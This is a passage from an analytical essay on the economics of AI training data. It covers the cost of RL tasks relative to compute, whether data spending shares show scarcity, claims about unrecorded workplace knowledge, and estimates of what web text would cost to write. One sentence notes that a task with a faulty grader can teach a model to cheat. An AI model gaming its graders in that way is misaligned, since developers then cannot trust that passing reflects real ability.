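Labels have become a large industry, but they are still a small part of what these companies spend. If Anthropic did spend a billion dollars on environments, that was about 5% to 7% of its nine-month computing bill. It would be a larger share of research computing alone, because the bill also covers answering customers' requests. OpenAI's projected spending on research computing alone is nearly three times willdepue's estimate for all data vendors combined.

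### Does expensive compute call for expensive tasks?

That small share might grow. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue that companies should pay more for each task as the cost of training on it rises. All three work at Mechanize, which builds RL environments.

They start with the price of using Grok 4, xAI's model, which was $15 per million tokens of output. A company that uses its chips for training can't sell answers with them at the same time, so they treat this price as the cost of the computing. They say that attempts at advanced training tasks already averaged around 100,000 tokens, and that lengths were growing fivefold a year, so they expected 500,000 tokens within a year. With 64 attempts at each task, the cost is

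500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480 per task per run

Companies use a task in several experiments and training runs. If they use it five times, the computing for that task costs $2,400. Erdil and colleagues argue that spending only $100 on the task itself would make little sense, because a poor task would waste much more money on computing than its low price saved.

A simple formula shows how this works. If a task costs c, the computing for it costs k, and a share q of the tasks are sound, then

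cost per sound task = (c + k) / q

Suppose half of the $100 tasks are sound, compared with 90% of the $1,000 tasks. (These shares are invented.)

| Computing per task | Cost per sound task, buying at $100 | Cost per sound task, buying at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $300 | $1,167 |
| $1,025 | $2,250 | $2,250 |
| $2,400 | $5,000 | $3,778 |

When computing is cheap, it is better to buy many cheap tasks and put up with the bad ones. Above $1,025 per task, careful work pays for itself. The formula understates the harm of bad tasks, because a task with a faulty grader can teach the model to cheat as well as waste computing time.

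The argument is sound, but the numbers are doubtful. DeepSeek reported 16 attempts per question for R1-Zero, and using 16 instead of 64 lowers the lifetime cost from $2,400 to $600. The price of Grok 4 also includes any profit xAI makes, so it overstates the cost for a company with spare chips. A developer also doesn't have to spend the full amount to find out that a task is bad. Microsoft tried each problem 16 times before training on it, which would cost $120 per problem at Mechanize's prices.

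Erdil and colleagues predicted that companies would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Barber and Denain's later range of $200 to $2,000 is mostly below that. Erdil and colleagues' company, Mechanize, would profit if the prediction came true, and their post ends with an advertisement for engineers to build environments.

Buyers' behavior is better evidence. ChinaTalk describes reports that Chinese laboratories buy exactly the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI, because they then know the data is good without using scarce computing time to test it. Buyers who do this are paying for quality to save compute, as we would expect if the argument is right.

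### Why the share of spending doesn't settle it

Total spending on labels doesn't measure how much another dollar's worth would improve the model. For example, the Minecraft agent's training depended on about $2,000 of labelled play, but buying more would barely have helped.

Suppose a model's performance depends on dollars spent on data, D, and on computing, C, in this way:

performance = constant × D^a × C^b

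Here a and b measure how strongly performance responds to spending on data and on computing, respectively. One more dollar on data helps (a/b) × (C/D) times as much as one more dollar on computing. If a company spends 5% of its budget on data and 95% on computing, C/D is 19.

| a/b | Value of another dollar on data, compared with a dollar on computing |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1.9 times as much |
| 1/19 | The same |
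| 1/40 | About half as much |

A company with a 5% data share could therefore be short of data, short of computing, or dividing its spending about right. The accounts give D and C, but not a or b. The claim that labels are the bottleneck because they cost more than computing has the same problem, since a high share could mean that labels are very useful or just that they are expensive.

Spending can also stay low because vendors can't supply more labels at the same quality. One founder told Barber and Denain that the only limit on the company's revenue was the difficulty of making more tasks that were good enough. That is more direct evidence of a shortage than any spending total, although it comes from a seller. If it's true of most vendors, AI companies want to buy more good tasks than they can get.

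Mercor's chief executive told CNN in February 2026 that annualised revenue was over $500 million, and by November he was claiming $3 billion. This growth shows strong demand, but also that one vendor could expand its output about sixfold in nine months, which would be difficult if suitable people were very scarce. Rising pay for the same kind of expert would be better evidence of scarcity, but the rates reported in January and October are for different professions, so they don't show whether pay has risen.

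Money doesn't always buy a usable label, either. Mercor hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics that would make a model funnier. Its chief executive told CNN that this was difficult because people disagree about what's funny, and that the work needed experts who knew how humour varies from place to place. Paying the same comedians to write more jokes wouldn't have resolved that disagreement.

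### Work that nobody has written down

willdepue argues that data limits AI for a more basic reason than price. Most of what people do at work never reaches the public web. Companies keep some of it in private files, and the rest is in employees' heads, such as which customer always pays late or what to do when two systems disagree. willdepue thinks current training methods could automate most knowledge work if developers had the data, and that models would be as good at accounting and legal advice as they are at software if they had been trained on equally complete records. The speed of automation would then depend on how fast somebody could collect them.

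Rare cases matter a lot in this argument. If a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole job without an error 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 98% of the time. A dataset that fixes the mistakes in the last 1% of steps could be worth more than one that brings the model from 90% to 91%. On this basis, willdepue expects data spending to pass $100 billion a year by 2030, up about fourteenfold from $7 billion.

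Mercor has published a result that fits the argument. EconoTimes reports that training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 1,928 tasks prepared by specialists raised its success rate on 480 separate test tasks from 16.1% to 27.3%. At $200 to $2,000 each, the training tasks would have cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million. But Mercor is advertising its own product, and the model still failed nearly three quarters of the test tasks.

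Programming has far more public data than accounting, but programs are also much easier to check automatically, which weakens the comparison between the two. Models may be better at software because of the data, the checking or both. If checking matters most, a million private accounting records would help less than willdepue expects, unless somebody also built graders for them.

One reader of the post doubts that companies with valuable records will sell them. Selling would often be against their interest, because an AI company could use the records to offer every competitor the same expertise. The reader adds that many publishers now regret the deals they made with OpenAI in 2023 and 2024. Mercor's recent growth gives some support to the doubt about selling, since its chief executive attributes that growth to businesses that are starting to evaluate and train their own models.

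The same reader suggests letting models learn on the job, inside the company that owns the data, without passing anything back to the developer. This would be a serious problem for willdepue's forecast, because AI companies wouldn't have to buy the records, even though the records would still matter.

Another reader thinks models could learn from less data, since a fruit fly learns to avoid a smell after a single electric shock. willdepue answers that even a perfectly efficient learner can't learn from records that don't exist. That is true of a company's undocumented habits, though an efficient learner might pick them up from a week of watching, as a new employee does. The reader also suggests simulating physical and biological systems to produce new data, but warns that this can't work for systems scientists don't yet understand well enough to model, such as the inside of a cell.

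### What the web would have cost

willdepue calls the internet a one-time subsidy to AI, because people spent decades writing text that developers later got for almost nothing. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated its size by asking what it would cost to have people write the training text from scratch.

The estimate uses deliberately low numbers. It assumes that writers produce 30 words a minute, with no time to think or revise, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a thousand words cost about $2.14 and a novel about $150. Even so, for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, paying people to write the training text would have cost at least ten times as much as training the model. The text would have cost about 300 times as much as training for GPT-4, and 6,000 times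 as much for DeepSeek-V3, which was unusually cheap to train.

At the same rate, the roughly 225 billion words that GPT-3 was trained on would have cost about $480 million. The 29.2 trillion unique tokens used to train Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 would have cost around $47 billion if we treat its code as ordinary prose. That is nearly seven times willdepue's estimate of what the whole industry spends on data in a year. Good writing costs much more than this rate. The Encyclopaedia Britannica would come to $85,560, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million to produce.

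These are replacement costs, so they don't show what developers would have paid. Most people would have written their web pages anyway. If developers had needed to buy every word, they would have trained on far fewer words and repeated them more often. But the estimate helps explain why labels stand out in a company's accounts. People put much more work into the pre-training text, but the company paid almost none of them, so that work hardly appears there.

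Kandpal and Raffel think developers should pay the people who wrote the training text, perhaps through royalties instead of a lump sum. Paying those writers even $3.85 an hour would have cost eight of the ten companies they examined more than a tenth of their annual revenue, and three of them more than all of it. They also present the opposing arguments that a programmer who learns from a blog post and gets a raise doesn't owe the blogger a share, and that compulsory payment might leave only the richest companies able to train large models. When the paper came out, courts hadn't settled whether American copyright law requires payment.
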